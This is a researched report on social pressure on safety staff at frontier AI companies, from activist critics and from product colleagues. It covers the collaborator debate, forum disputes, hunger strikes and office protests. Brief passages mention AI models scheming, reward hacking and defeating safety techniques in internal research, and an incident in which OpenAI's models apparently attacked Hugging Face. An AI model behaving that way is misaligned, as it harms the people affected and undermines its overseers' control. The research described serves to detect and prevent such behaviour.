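# Social pressure on AI company safety staff from activists and from colleagues

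## Who the safety staff are and who judges them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini), develop the most capable AI models. Each employs safety staff, people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's own AI. Some work on alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. Others work on testing, safeguards against misuse or safety policy.

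Safety staff at AI companies can be judged for their job by both activists and colleagues, even in the same week. Some people outside the company who fear a catastrophe from AI regard them as collaborators who lend their skill and good name to a dangerous project. Some colleagues who build and sell products see them as obstacles, or as disloyal.

### The daily work

Job adverts describe the work plainly, though in a flattering light. According to OpenAI's advert *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, the Agent Safety team starts from incidents in which an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, did something harmful. Researchers turn the failure into training material, build a measurement to detect whether it recurs, and add an oversight system to catch what the training misses. Projects on the company's Alignment team last three to six months, with shorter sprints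 to deploy oversight tools, according to *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*. That team tests for covert actions and for scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

Some of the work looks perverse at first sight. One sample project in Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is to train language models to defeat the company's own safety techniques and see how well they succeed. Researchers on the same team deliberately build misaligned models to learn how misalignment arises.

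Other safety staff mostly write and negotiate. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before quitting in 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, describes jobs in which much of the work was contact with outsiders. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, while OpenAI investigated how its models had come to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. Wang co-led the programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

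The OpenAI and Anthropic job adverts offer salaries between $250,000 and $500,000 plus equity, so safety staff usually own a small share of the company whose risks they measure.

### Where the teams sit

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

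A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and maintains that the team still exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior people within existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI adds that these people all report to Jain.

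Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists other departures, including Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment. These exits mean that many remaining staff have had to prove themselves to new managers. They are not in themselves evidence of social pressure, since people leave jobs for many reasons.

Anthropic spreads the work more widely. Its *Research* page lists teams for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), societal impacts and economic research, as well as a Frontier Red Team that studies what the models could do in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company placed the Red Team and two other teams in a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder. A separate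 Safeguards organisation, which Anthropic described in 2025, maintains the rules for users and builds the systems that enforce them.

Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company. In 2024 it had an AGI Safety and Alignment team for long-term risks, in the same organisation as a team responsible for the safety of current Gemini models. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, DeepMind once offered alignment researchers more money, time and prestige than a university could. From about 2022, as DeepMind and OpenAI turned to commercial products, both tightened their control over what staff could publish.

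### Safety work and capabilities work

Capabilities work makes AI models more powerful, for example by making them better at programming or able to work longer without supervision. Safety work aims to make a model less harmful at whatever level of power it has. Some tasks clearly belong to only one category. Training a model to sabotage the company's safeguards so that researchers can repair them is safety work, and it does not improve the product customers buy.

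Much of the rest is hard to classify, including work on reward modelling. To train a model on human feedback, a company collects people's ratings of the model's answers. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, and adjusts the first model until its answers score well. If the reward model is crude, the first model can find ways to score highly without doing what people wanted, which is called reward hacking. A more accurate reward model leaves less room for this, which makes the first model both safer and more useful, and therefore easier to sell. In *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models*, Anthropic asks for research that improves both capabilities and safety.

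OpenAI is just as open about the overlap. Its job advert *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* gives the team's goal as building "safer, more capable base models", which are models that have not yet learned to act as assistants. In its Alignment Oversight advert, OpenAI seeks people who see safety and usefulness as "coupled goals". Anthropic also has researchers building AI systems to speed up alignment research, and systems that can do that would presumably speed up capabilities research too.

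The companies present all this as a strength, and it may be one. But someone who wants AI development to slow down could read the same adverts and see capabilities work labelled as safety, while a product manager could wonder why safety needs its own team. Both readings are plausible, so safety staff can face criticism from both sides for the same project.

### The audience outside

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, forum writers and friends who worry about catastrophic risk from AI. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and with the rationalist movement, whose members gather on the forum LessWrong and try to reason better. Funding also connects the network. Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also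 the main funder of Transformer, so Transformer's reporting on the community comes partly from inside it.

Members of the AI safety movement disagree about the companies. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024 and asked what mistakes the movement had made. Common answers were that it had contributed to a race between the leading companies by supporting them, and that it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause in AI development. McLean warns that the sample is not representative. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest and most pessimistic organisations in the field, took part, so the companies' harshest critics may be missing.

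Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI campaign publicly to pause or stop frontier AI, and they distrust the AI safety community's habit of working inside companies and governments. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that some people in AI safety still sort companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", when all of them are in the same race to the bottom. A related worry is safety-washing, the use of safety work or safety staff to make a company look more careful than it is. The protests have mostly been small. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, attributed this to temperament, saying that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

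### The audience inside

Product colleagues are employees whose success depends mainly on building, shipping or selling models and products. Safety staff have to work with them because a fix for a dangerous behaviour has no effect until somebody puts it into a training run or a product. The Agent Safety role, as advertised, involves close work with the capabilities and training teams. Anthropic similarly warns in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that many of its safety goals will require people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines.

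Unlike outside critics, managers decide on safety staff's pay, promotion and dismissal. They also set the timetable, and Robinson argued on leaving that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care.

Staff are not divided into two camps. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which popularised a term Wang had coined. They also write that they could raise concerns and disagree openly until they were dismissed.

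### A shared social world

AI company safety staff often have the same friends as their outside critics, though oil executives and climate campaigners seldom do. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made fun of this in 2022 by imagining a fossil fuel industry that worked the way he said AI safety did. Oil companies and environmentalists would belong to one "fossil fuel community", in which Exxon and Shell did "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace did "fossil fuel safety". Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron, and everyone would go to the same parties.

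The explanation is that people who feared AI had helped to create the companies that others with the same fear now wanted to oppose. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early advocate of AI safety. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safeguard against dangerous AI. Safety researchers from OpenAI then left to start Anthropic, and by Alexander's account most of the $580 million it raised in an early funding round came from rationalists and effective altruists. Alexander used the comparison with Exxon to show this difference, since environmentalists did not found Exxon.

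Alexander suggested that readers might "glare a little" at a friend who took a job in capabilities research, but he opposed open hostility towards the companies. His essay presents safety teams as allies who do good work, a view that later critics dispute.

The ties have lasted, so a critic of safety staff may be a former or future colleague. Transformer reported that it is hard to find an AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area who has no close friends, coworkers or lovers in the same office or at a frontier company. That is a journalist's impression rather than a count, but the careers of the three dismissed researchers fit it. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies misalignment from outside the companies. Apollo and METR are also among the four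 organisations that began assessing OpenAI's systems from inside the company in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

It is unclear how many safety staff belong to this social world. OpenAI tells applicants for its Agent Safety team that they don't need previous experience in safety or alignment. Someone from ordinary software engineering may know nobody who goes to those parties, and a protester's bad opinion may do them very little social harm.

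### Stigma, dual stigma and cross-pressure

Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963), the standard sociological treatment of the subject, describes stigma as a mark that leads others to discount or avoid a person because of the person's group or role. An employer who sees a prison sentence on an application and stops reading judges the whole applicant by that one fact. Goffman insisted that whether something counts as a stigma depends on who is looking. He observed that in some jobs people without a degree conceal the fact, while in others the few who have one keep quiet about it.

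A person faces dual stigma when two opposed groups discredit them for the same job, each for a different reason. For example, if a police officer grew up in a neighbourhood that distrusts the police, old friends might see them as a sell-out, while some fellow officers might doubt their loyalty.

Someone is under cross-pressure when groups that are important to them demand incompatible things. Paul Lazarsfeld and other researchers made the idea familiar in the 1940s through studies of American voters. The everyday example is still a voter whose family expects them to vote for one party and whose workmates expect them to vote for the other.

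Dual stigma concerns how others regard a person, and cross-pressure concerns what others ask of that person, so either can occur alone. A safety researcher whose friends all work at the same company might face strangers shouting outside the office and colleagues grumbling inside it, yet feel no pull towards the strangers' demands. Cross-pressure depends on caring what both groups think, which is why the social world that safety staff share with activists matters.

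### The kinds of evidence

Direct evidence about safety staff comes mostly from named testimony, forum debate and news reports. Testimony such as the letter from Korbak and colleagues is good evidence of what its writers experienced, but people tend to speak freely only after leaving, and often in the middle of a dispute. Forum threads show which accusations circulate and how staff answer them, but give little idea of how many employees read the threads or are bothered by the accusations. News reports include accounts from people who will not speak under their own names, but are somewhat less reliable. The outlet that relayed the Preparedness story, for example, later conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first.

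Interview studies of corporate AI ethics staff cover a related occupation. These employees work on harms such as unfair treatment by algorithms. Like safety staff, they must persuade product teams, but they have less reason to fear that their friends will call them collaborators. Research on other occupations and in general social psychology offers better measurements but is less closely related to AI safety work, so each finding needs an argument for why it should apply to an AI company.

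None of these sources is a survey that measured both pressures on safety staff. McLean's interviews come closest in form, but the questions were about the future of AI and the movement's mistakes, not how interviewees' friends or colleagues had treated them. The evidence is enough to establish that each pressure exists and to suggest how it works, but not to estimate what share of safety staff feel either one.

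## The case that safety staff are collaborators, and the replies

In 2016 Holly Elmore, now of PauseAI US, thought that people who feared AI should, on balance, try to get safety staff into OpenAI. The company was small and presented itself as a safety project, so a few careful people might have shaped its standards. By April 2025 Elmore held the opposite view. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore told everyone working at frontier AI companies to quit and likened those who stayed to henchmen on a supervillain's project.

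Elmore put the turning point at the release of ChatGPT, after which the companies had a valuable product and were openly racing. Remmelt Ellen, another forum writer, had argued in early 2024, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, that even safety research inside these companies does more harm than good. Together the two posts claim that safety work helps companies build and sell stronger models, that safety teams make a company look more trustworthy than it is, that the company changes its employees more than they change it, and that working there silences employees and their friends.

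Both posts are arguments by outside critics, not studies of employees. The fullest reply is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with roots in effective altruism. The current version dates mostly from August 2024 and draws on three surveys of people the organisation considers experts. Koehler (2024) announced the update and explained that events since the first version had made the organisation more worried about such jobs. 80,000 Hours' verdict is "it's complicated", though it still recommends some safety roles. It is not a neutral party. It discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president.

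### Safety work that improves the product

Ellen treats the overlap between safety work and capabilities work as a reason to stay away. Techniques for inspecting a model or making it follow instructions also help engineers turn it into a product. A researcher who studies a dangerous capability may give colleagues the idea of building it. Meanwhile, engineers keep making models larger and connecting them to more outside systems. Ellen believes the possible interactions multiply faster than anyone can invent methods to contain them, so safety work makes the product easier to sell without making it safe.

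80,000 Hours concedes a good deal of this, giving the example of training on human feedback. Most researchers count it as an alignment technique, and it has helped developers control their models, but it has also arguably sped up the whole field, leaving less time to deal with the risks. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, though it says experts disagree strongly about which research does.

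The main argument for doing such work inside a company is access. Employees can use more computing power, better experimental tools and stronger models than outsiders can, which helps when a method has to work on the most powerful models. They also know more about what the company is planning, and staff who write safety rules can talk to the people who will have to follow them.

Another defense, made by a commenter under Ellen's post, is that if a careful researcher turns down a safety job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less motivated by safety. 80,000 Hours distrusts the usual version of this argument, that a harmful job is acceptable because somebody else would do it anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects better work from them than from the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that good candidates are scarce. By the same reasoning, hiring a talented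 safety researcher makes a real difference, which improves safety if the work is useful but does harm if Ellen is right. The replacement argument therefore can't settle the dispute, because it matters only once people agree on whether the work is good.

Elmore expected that almost nothing would change at the companies if every effective altruist left. A reader asked why the companies then paid them so much. Another reader, answering for Elmore, suggested that these employees might be helping to build lucrative AI without making the companies more careful or solving the hard parts of alignment.

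Much of this is empirical. Researchers could measure how much a safety team's published method improves a model at ordinary tasks and how much it reduces harmful behaviour. It would be harder to estimate how soon product engineers would have found the method without the safety team. Ellen's prediction that containment will fail for much more powerful systems is also a factual claim, but no experiment on today's models can settle it.

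### Lending the company a good name

Ellen says safety-washing makes a company look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers, all of whom may be misled. Elmore added that effective altruists were misled too, since many of them kept believing that OpenAI and Anthropic were on their side because both had effective altruists on their safety teams.

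In 2023 Ellen also wrote to 80,000 Hours, which recommends jobs at AI companies, to object that its job board included posts in IT support and product engineering at those companies. The board described its listings as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. The organisation removed one listing. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original version of the career review, replied publicly that working at these companies could be the best step for some readers, even outside safety. A commenter then asked whether the recommendation itself made the companies look good. 80,000 Hours has since become more cautious, and now advises readers to avoid most non-safety roles, including sales and communications, unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping them.

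OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is the strongest evidence for the charge. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. In spring 2024 several senior members resigned over a lack of support, reportedly because the team never received that share. OpenAI then dissolved the team. This case is unusually informative because outsiders could compare the promise with what the team got.

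There is also evidence that safety staff do more than improve a company's image. In 2023, Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that base the precautions the company must take on a model's abilities. 80,000 Hours believes this led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar rules. Critics could answer that written rules are another form of advertising, so the test is whether a company ever delays or changes a profitable product because of them.

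Ellen and the defenders disagree most sharply about what would happen if the careful people stayed away. The commenter who raised replacement thought companies would go on safety-washing, only slightly less well. Ellen would prefer that, because having less talented and less reputable people in the jobs would make it easier for outsiders to see the companies as Ellen does and to restrict them.

Researchers could test whether a safety team earns a company goodwill by showing job applicants, voters or legislators descriptions of the same company with and without a safety team, and measuring how much they trust it. Ellen cites no experiment of this kind, so the size of the effect is a guess.

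### Who changes whom

Elmore finds it absurd to think that one effective altruist could steer a thousand-person company with duties to its investors, and says "the influence goes entirely the other way". In Elmore's view, the company changes new employees so gradually that they won't notice.

Ellen describes two ways this could happen. Managers can order safety researchers to do work they never agreed to do, and those who refuse can lose their jobs. Working long hours with equally well-paid colleagues also makes it hard to judge independently. Ellen had heard third-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend part of their time preparing Gemini for launch, but could not confirm it.

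A reader who was unsure about Elmore's conclusion still found it plausible that people tend to underestimate how much money and prestige affect their beliefs, and to overestimate their influence on others. The reader argued, in part, that the total influence people give one another must equal the total they receive, so if nearly everyone in a company believes that they give more than they receive, many of them must be wrong. This is a good reason for modesty, but it applies to any workplace and does not show that safety staff are the ones who are mistaken.

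80,000 Hours takes seriously the risk that people who work at AI companies will change their minds under the influence of those around them, for reasons they would not have endorsed beforehand. Some of the people it consulted warned against these jobs because of this risk. It thinks a complete reversal is unlikely and notes that colleagues may have good arguments. Some employees also stay longer than they think they should because their pay grows over time. 80,000 Hours advises readers not to take a job mainly to change a company's culture.

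Others are more hopeful about company culture. The commenter under Ellen's post argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so staff at a company where some people argue persuasively that AI could kill everyone will end up more worried than staff at one where nobody does. The commenter thought a worried capabilities engineer might have even more effect than a safety specialist, because colleagues expect the specialist to worry. One of Elmore's critics also said the claim that corruption is inevitable did not match their impression of people at these companies.

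80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which urges company employees to use their influence while they still have it, gives a more recent example. OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, in public and in private, and obtained clarifications and commitments. This is evidence that staff can influence a company on some issues, but it is less relevant to Elmore's point, which was about whether they could slow down model development.

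Researchers could measure how employees change by surveying them before they join a company and again a few years later. The surveys would also need to include people who received similar offers but went elsewhere, because everyone's views shift as AI advances, and those who accept may have been more optimistic to begin with. Measuring how the company changes would require internal records of which decisions managers reversed after safety staff objected.

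Both sides give similar practical advice. The reader who made the arithmetical argument suggested that staff live well below their AI company salaries, keep enough friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them leave. 80,000 Hours tells employees to stay financially and psychologically ready to quit, and not to let their social circle shrink to people whose incomes depend on the company.

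### Silence inside and outside

Elmore considered silence the real harm. Some people can't speak because they have signed confidentiality agreements. Others have never worked at an AI company but stay quiet because they hope to, want to cooperate with people who do, or trust their friends' judgement that a company is good. The movement loses the voices of many people besides the employees.

A critic commenting on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the announcement of a video channel, said that ethically motivated people who might have accepted an academic salary had a "green light" to join AI companies instead. The critic believed this had weakened the role universities could have played as independent critics and advisers to governments.

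The clearest evidence of silencing is about former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. According to 80,000 Hours, the agreements also barred them from acknowledging that the agreements existed. OpenAI stopped after a public outcry.

One of Elmore's critics accepted that such pressures exist but thought they were stronger among people seeking jobs in AI policy. On this view, Elmore had shown only that some effective altruists should keep their distance from the companies. The critic added that working at a company can help a person get heard. Google DeepMind had recently published a paper on safety and security, and the critic thought it would have had much less effect on public debate if an unknown group had published it.

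Elmore dismissed such papers as toothless. The two disagreed about what could prevent a disaster. Elmore thought the science would not be ready in time and the public had to come to see building ever larger models as wrong. The critic thought a pause would be very hard to achieve without something like a scientific consensus, which company papers could help create. Counting how often employees speak would not resolve this, because the two would still disagree about whether what employees say helps.

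80,000 Hours points to Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead and now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and to Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote the widely read forecast *AI 2027*. Their careers suggest that having worked at a company adds authority, but both did this work after leaving. The OpenAI employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition are better evidence that employment does not silence everyone.

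Insiders may also be able to warn governments. In 2024, Ellen said they did not know of any researcher who had blown the whistle on an AI company. The commenter replied that there was nothing to reveal yet, since everybody knew what the companies were trying to build and no existing model could threaten humanity. Ellen thought that waiting for such a model would leave no margin for error, and that employees could already expose other wrongs, such as illegally collected training data. An OpenAI whistleblower has since testified about AI safety before a US Senate committee. It is uncertain how much such warnings achieve, and 80,000 Hours cautions that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will often make no difference and may backfire.

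In *Safety researchers should take public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau want the community to praise people who join an AI company while openly criticising the race to build AI, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join in silence. They also say influential employees should press their company to promise not to punish such criticism, and should tell the public if it refuses. One participant in the discussion opposed a pause or ban on AI development but agreed that OpenAI employees should feel free to call for one.

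This standard is fairer than condemning everyone, but outsiders can't tell an employee who argues hard in private meetings and says nothing in public from one who has stopped caring.

### Stigma as a strategy

Some critics want to make the job shameful as well as argue against it. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described how this could work in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). He expected lost jobs and vivid accidents to turn the public against AI. People would then see AI research as an evil career, and researchers would lose friends, partners and status. Many would leave, since their skills would let them move easily to computer games or cybersecurity. Investors and suppliers would pull out for similar reasons, and governments would find it easier to pass strict laws.

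In the essay, Miller predicted the backlash but expressly took no position on whether it would be good. He later advocated it in a LessWrong discussion, where he called on people who feared AI to denounce company employees as traitors to their species, and to offer them redemption if they left and revealed what they had seen. He argued that nobody will believe a warning of extinction from people who stay on friendly terms with those causing the danger. He also thought laws need moral feeling behind them, because police and officials won't use force to uphold a rule they don't believe in. His precedents included the campaigns against slavery and landmines.

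Other forum writers have argued for ostracism among effective altruists in particular. Effective altruists care what their peers think, the argument goes, so withdrawing respect could affect them even if the rest of the industry took no notice. One writer compared this to their own veganism, which they admitted was partly an attempt to be liked by people they admired.

But if shame works best on people who care about the critics' opinion, it may drive out the most conscientious employees first. Miller himself predicted that researchers "sensitive to social pressure" would leave, and observed that fields with a long history of stigma, such as intelligence research, fill up with disagreeable and thick-skinned people. For example, if 20 of a hypothetical company's 100 employees feared a catastrophe from AI, and shame persuaded 10 of them and 4 of the other 80 to quit, the share who feared a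 catastrophe would fall from 20% to about 12%.

No study of AI company staff has tested this. The objection also matters only if the people who leave were doing some good, which Elmore denies. Elmore would be glad to see them go, expecting the companies to carry on as before and the movement outside to gain clearer voices. Anyone who thinks safety staff restrain their colleagues has to count their departure as a loss.

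Shame could also weaken the employees who stay. 80,000 Hours believes that friends outside the company help safety staff keep their judgement. If so, critics who end those friendships make the corruption they fear more likely. The organisation also thinks these jobs suit people who are less sensitive than average to social pressure. That trait should help an employee resist the company, but it would also make them harder for activists to shame.

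Hostility may also make researchers harder to persuade. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, warns that a capabilities researcher who meets hostility will dismiss better arguments later, believing they have heard them all before. An alignment researcher at OpenAI reacted in a similar way during Miller's LessWrong discussion, after others brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. The researcher doubted that the tactic would work and did not want to engage with people who made such comparisons. This is direct testimony from only one member of safety staff, and an employee whom the shaming had persuaded would be unlikely to post about it.

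Miller's historical examples also provide little evidence about whether shaming researchers works. As another participant pointed out, campaigns against nuclear weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels mostly attacked companies and their leaders, and hardly tried to stigmatise ordinary researchers.

People can criticise a career without trying to make someone an outcast. *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a forum post from March 2023 prompted by a joke at a party, argued against passing judgement on safety staff unless they ask for feedback. Many readers disagreed. One recalled FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and whose founder had been a prominent effective altruist. The reader argued that people might have learned a great deal if they had confronted FTX employees with their suspicions. Employees also deserve to know when others think their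 work is harmful. This is a strong case for candour, but it gives little support to ostracism, because people seldom answer frankly when they expect punishment.

### Safety staff or everyone

The critics target different groups. Ellen wrote specifically about technical safety researchers. Elmore told all employees to quit, but the argument that they won't reform the company is aimed at those who joined to do good, since engineers who came for the money weren't trying to reform it. Miller's forecast covered AI researchers in general, and his later appeal explicitly included people in "AI safety" jobs, whose work he called performative. Others in that discussion supported stigma only for those responsible for building frontier AI.

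Many in the AI safety community, like Scott Alexander, are harder on capabilities staff than on safety staff. In the 2023 discussion, one of the sternest commenters also distinguished between the two, but judged people even more harshly if they did capabilities work and called it safety. The commenter complained that a company could easily label a job as safety when its main result was more revenue. Since much of the work serves both safety and capabilities, a safety researcher's reputation with such critics may depend on how the critics classify a single project.

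The condemnation can also extend to people who have never worked for an AI company. In the discussion of *Influence from within on AI doesn’t work so bye bye*, a reader who was donating to PauseAI objected to being dismissed along with the effective altruists who build AI. Another participant cited a survey of Effective Altruism Forum users in which 39% wanted AI paused immediately or advanced AI never built, and only 5% wanted to speed up AI development.

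## How outside criticism reaches employees: parties, forums and protests

An argument against working at an AI company becomes social pressure only when an employee hears it from other people, or expects to. Those people may be friends at a party, strangers on a forum or protesters outside the office.

### Remarks at parties

The forum post *Please don’t criticize EAs who “sell out” to OpenAI and Anthropic* grew out of a joke its author overheard at a party in the San Francisco Bay Area during an effective altruism conference. A guest was teasing a friend who worked at a large AI safety organisation. The joke was that the organisation was making AI more powerful, so anyone who worked there was selling out and making a catastrophe more likely. The author thought the joke mostly harmless but feared that such remarks were becoming a habit.

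At another party, the author told someone that they "work on AI" and was told off, apparently before the person knew what the job was. The author quickly explained that they did nothing cutting-edge, but felt they shouldn't have had to at a casual event.

The post originally warned against setting "AI capabilities people" against "true" AI safety people. The author used "AI capabilities people" to mean safety staff at big companies, but many readers took the post as a defence of people who make models more powerful. The author crossed the phrase out and explained that it was shorthand based on what people said at events. If partygoers used it the same way, they were refusing to count these employees as safety staff.

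Both stories are weak evidence because they come from one writer, who was not on a frontier company's safety staff, and we don't know how the friend took the joke.

A commenter described a gentler encounter at a conference party, where they asked a capabilities developer from Anthropic how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was. He said 50%. The commenter thought he had not given safety much thought, and remembered being polite and perhaps asking what effect he thought his own work had on the risk. That question could hurt more than a joke, because he had just said a catastrophe was as likely as not.

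Some readers thought such criticism was sometimes owed. The one who brought up FTX pointed out that the post's reasoning would also protect someone who advertised cigarettes from criticism. This reader saw criticism as a way to test good faith, since people who have considered the objections to their job will have answers that open-ended questions may never bring out. Another reader believed that effective altruists at these companies often did good, but still rejected the rule against unsolicited feedback, arguing that nobody waits for permission before telling a friend not to drive drunk.

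In the comments, the author conceded that it was fair to tell safety staff that their approach would fail or that they should consider working elsewhere, but called it unacceptable to tell them that their choice of employer showed they weren't serious about safety. A reader replied that the remarks the author considered fair also sounded like criticism.

The author's distinction is still useful, because an employee can answer an objection to a project more easily than a verdict on their character. But the two may be hard to tell apart when the critic's respect for the employee depends on the answer. The stern commenter who objected to labelling capabilities work as safety did not want people to remain community members in good standing if they worked on capabilities without a very good reason. The commenter would still trade with them and ask for their advice, but would deny them the trust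 and institutional support that membership brings. Safety staff would avoid this as long as the commenter agreed that their work was safety work.

### Forum posts and public appeals

Online critics can address a company's whole staff without knowing any of them, as Elmore did in calling on everyone to quit. Greg Colbourn made a similar appeal in a comment on Abraham Rowe's *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), a post about effective altruism's closeness to Anthropic. Colbourn told the company's employees to resign with a big public statement and not to wait for it to go public. Having millions to donate would be pointless, Colbourn argued, if everyone died soon because of how the millions were made. Employees can avoid online criticism more easily than criticism from a friend, but the accusation stays online, where friends and future employers can find it.

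Another participant, Nick Laing, made a milder proposal that readers give somewhat less weight to the opinions of people who have money or power at stake, citing Holden Karnofsky's defence of changes to Anthropic's safety plan. Many professions treat conflicts of interest this way. The rule is awkward to apply to safety staff because they get both their shares and their inside knowledge from the same job.

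Ben West, another participant, said he knew of few people whom AI money had corrupted. Those who went to work on training Anthropic's models seemed to him to have been comfortable with the idea beforehand. Another commenter replied that clever people corrupted by money would still seem thoughtful and give reasons that were hard to dismiss. If that is true, an honest employee has no obvious way to clear their name, since a corrupted one could argue just as well.

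Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026 with a long post on X. The post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because AI was coming anyway, or call for different conditions.

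Coxon also had an answer to suspicions like Laing's. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up the company's value.

Two leaders of Anthropic's safety work replied publicly and agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, confirmed that people at the company really believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that employees worried more the more senior they were. He wrote that companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

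These replies come directly from safety staff, and they show that public criticism doesn't always make its targets defensive. Hubinger and Marks accepted Coxon's description of the danger but stayed at the company after he left. Both are senior, however, and a new recruit might feel less free to agree with a critic in front of millions of people.

### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. He called on Anthropic's employees, as well as its managers and directors, to stop their "reckless actions" and repair the harm already done.

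Reichstadter demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day he handed a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. About two weeks later, when The San Francisco Standard published its report, Anthropic had not responded publicly.

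Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London a few days after Reichstadter began his. Trazzi also addressed employees, but he asked for less than Reichstadter had. He wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all other major companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi soon fainted and ended his strike on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet carried on. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days, according to Futurism.

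Only executives could have met most of these demands. Addressing employees as well turned a dispute over company policy into a matter of individual conscience. In a video call, Reichstadter reminded Sheremet of the biblical story in which God agrees to spare the city of Sodom if it contains ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. The comparison allowed that some employees might be good people, but it also called into question the integrity of everyone who worked there.

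Someone who came to the office every weekday that month would have passed Reichstadter about 20 times. One man in a chair is also harder to ignore than a passing march, particularly when the number on his sign goes up each day. This is an inference about how often staff encountered the criticism, and there is no comparable evidence of how they felt about it.

### Crowds at the office door

In early March 2026, about three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, shortly after the company replaced Anthropic as the US military's main supplier of AI. According to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, the protesters chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street, while a few people went in and out of the building, "studiously avoiding eye contact".

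The reporter only assumed that these people were employees. Even if they were, they may have looked away out of shame, fear or irritation, or because city dwellers often hurry past demonstrations.

The protesters objected to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and some also objected to data centres, billionaires, lost jobs or human extinction. Most of their anger had little to do with safety teams. Most of those who spoke to Platformer used AI regularly, and several were devoted to Claude, so a safety researcher at Anthropic might have found the event flattering. There were some personal ties to the companies. One organiser had worked in tech and knew people at the big AI companies. He complained that this was not what "we" had come to Silicon Valley to build.

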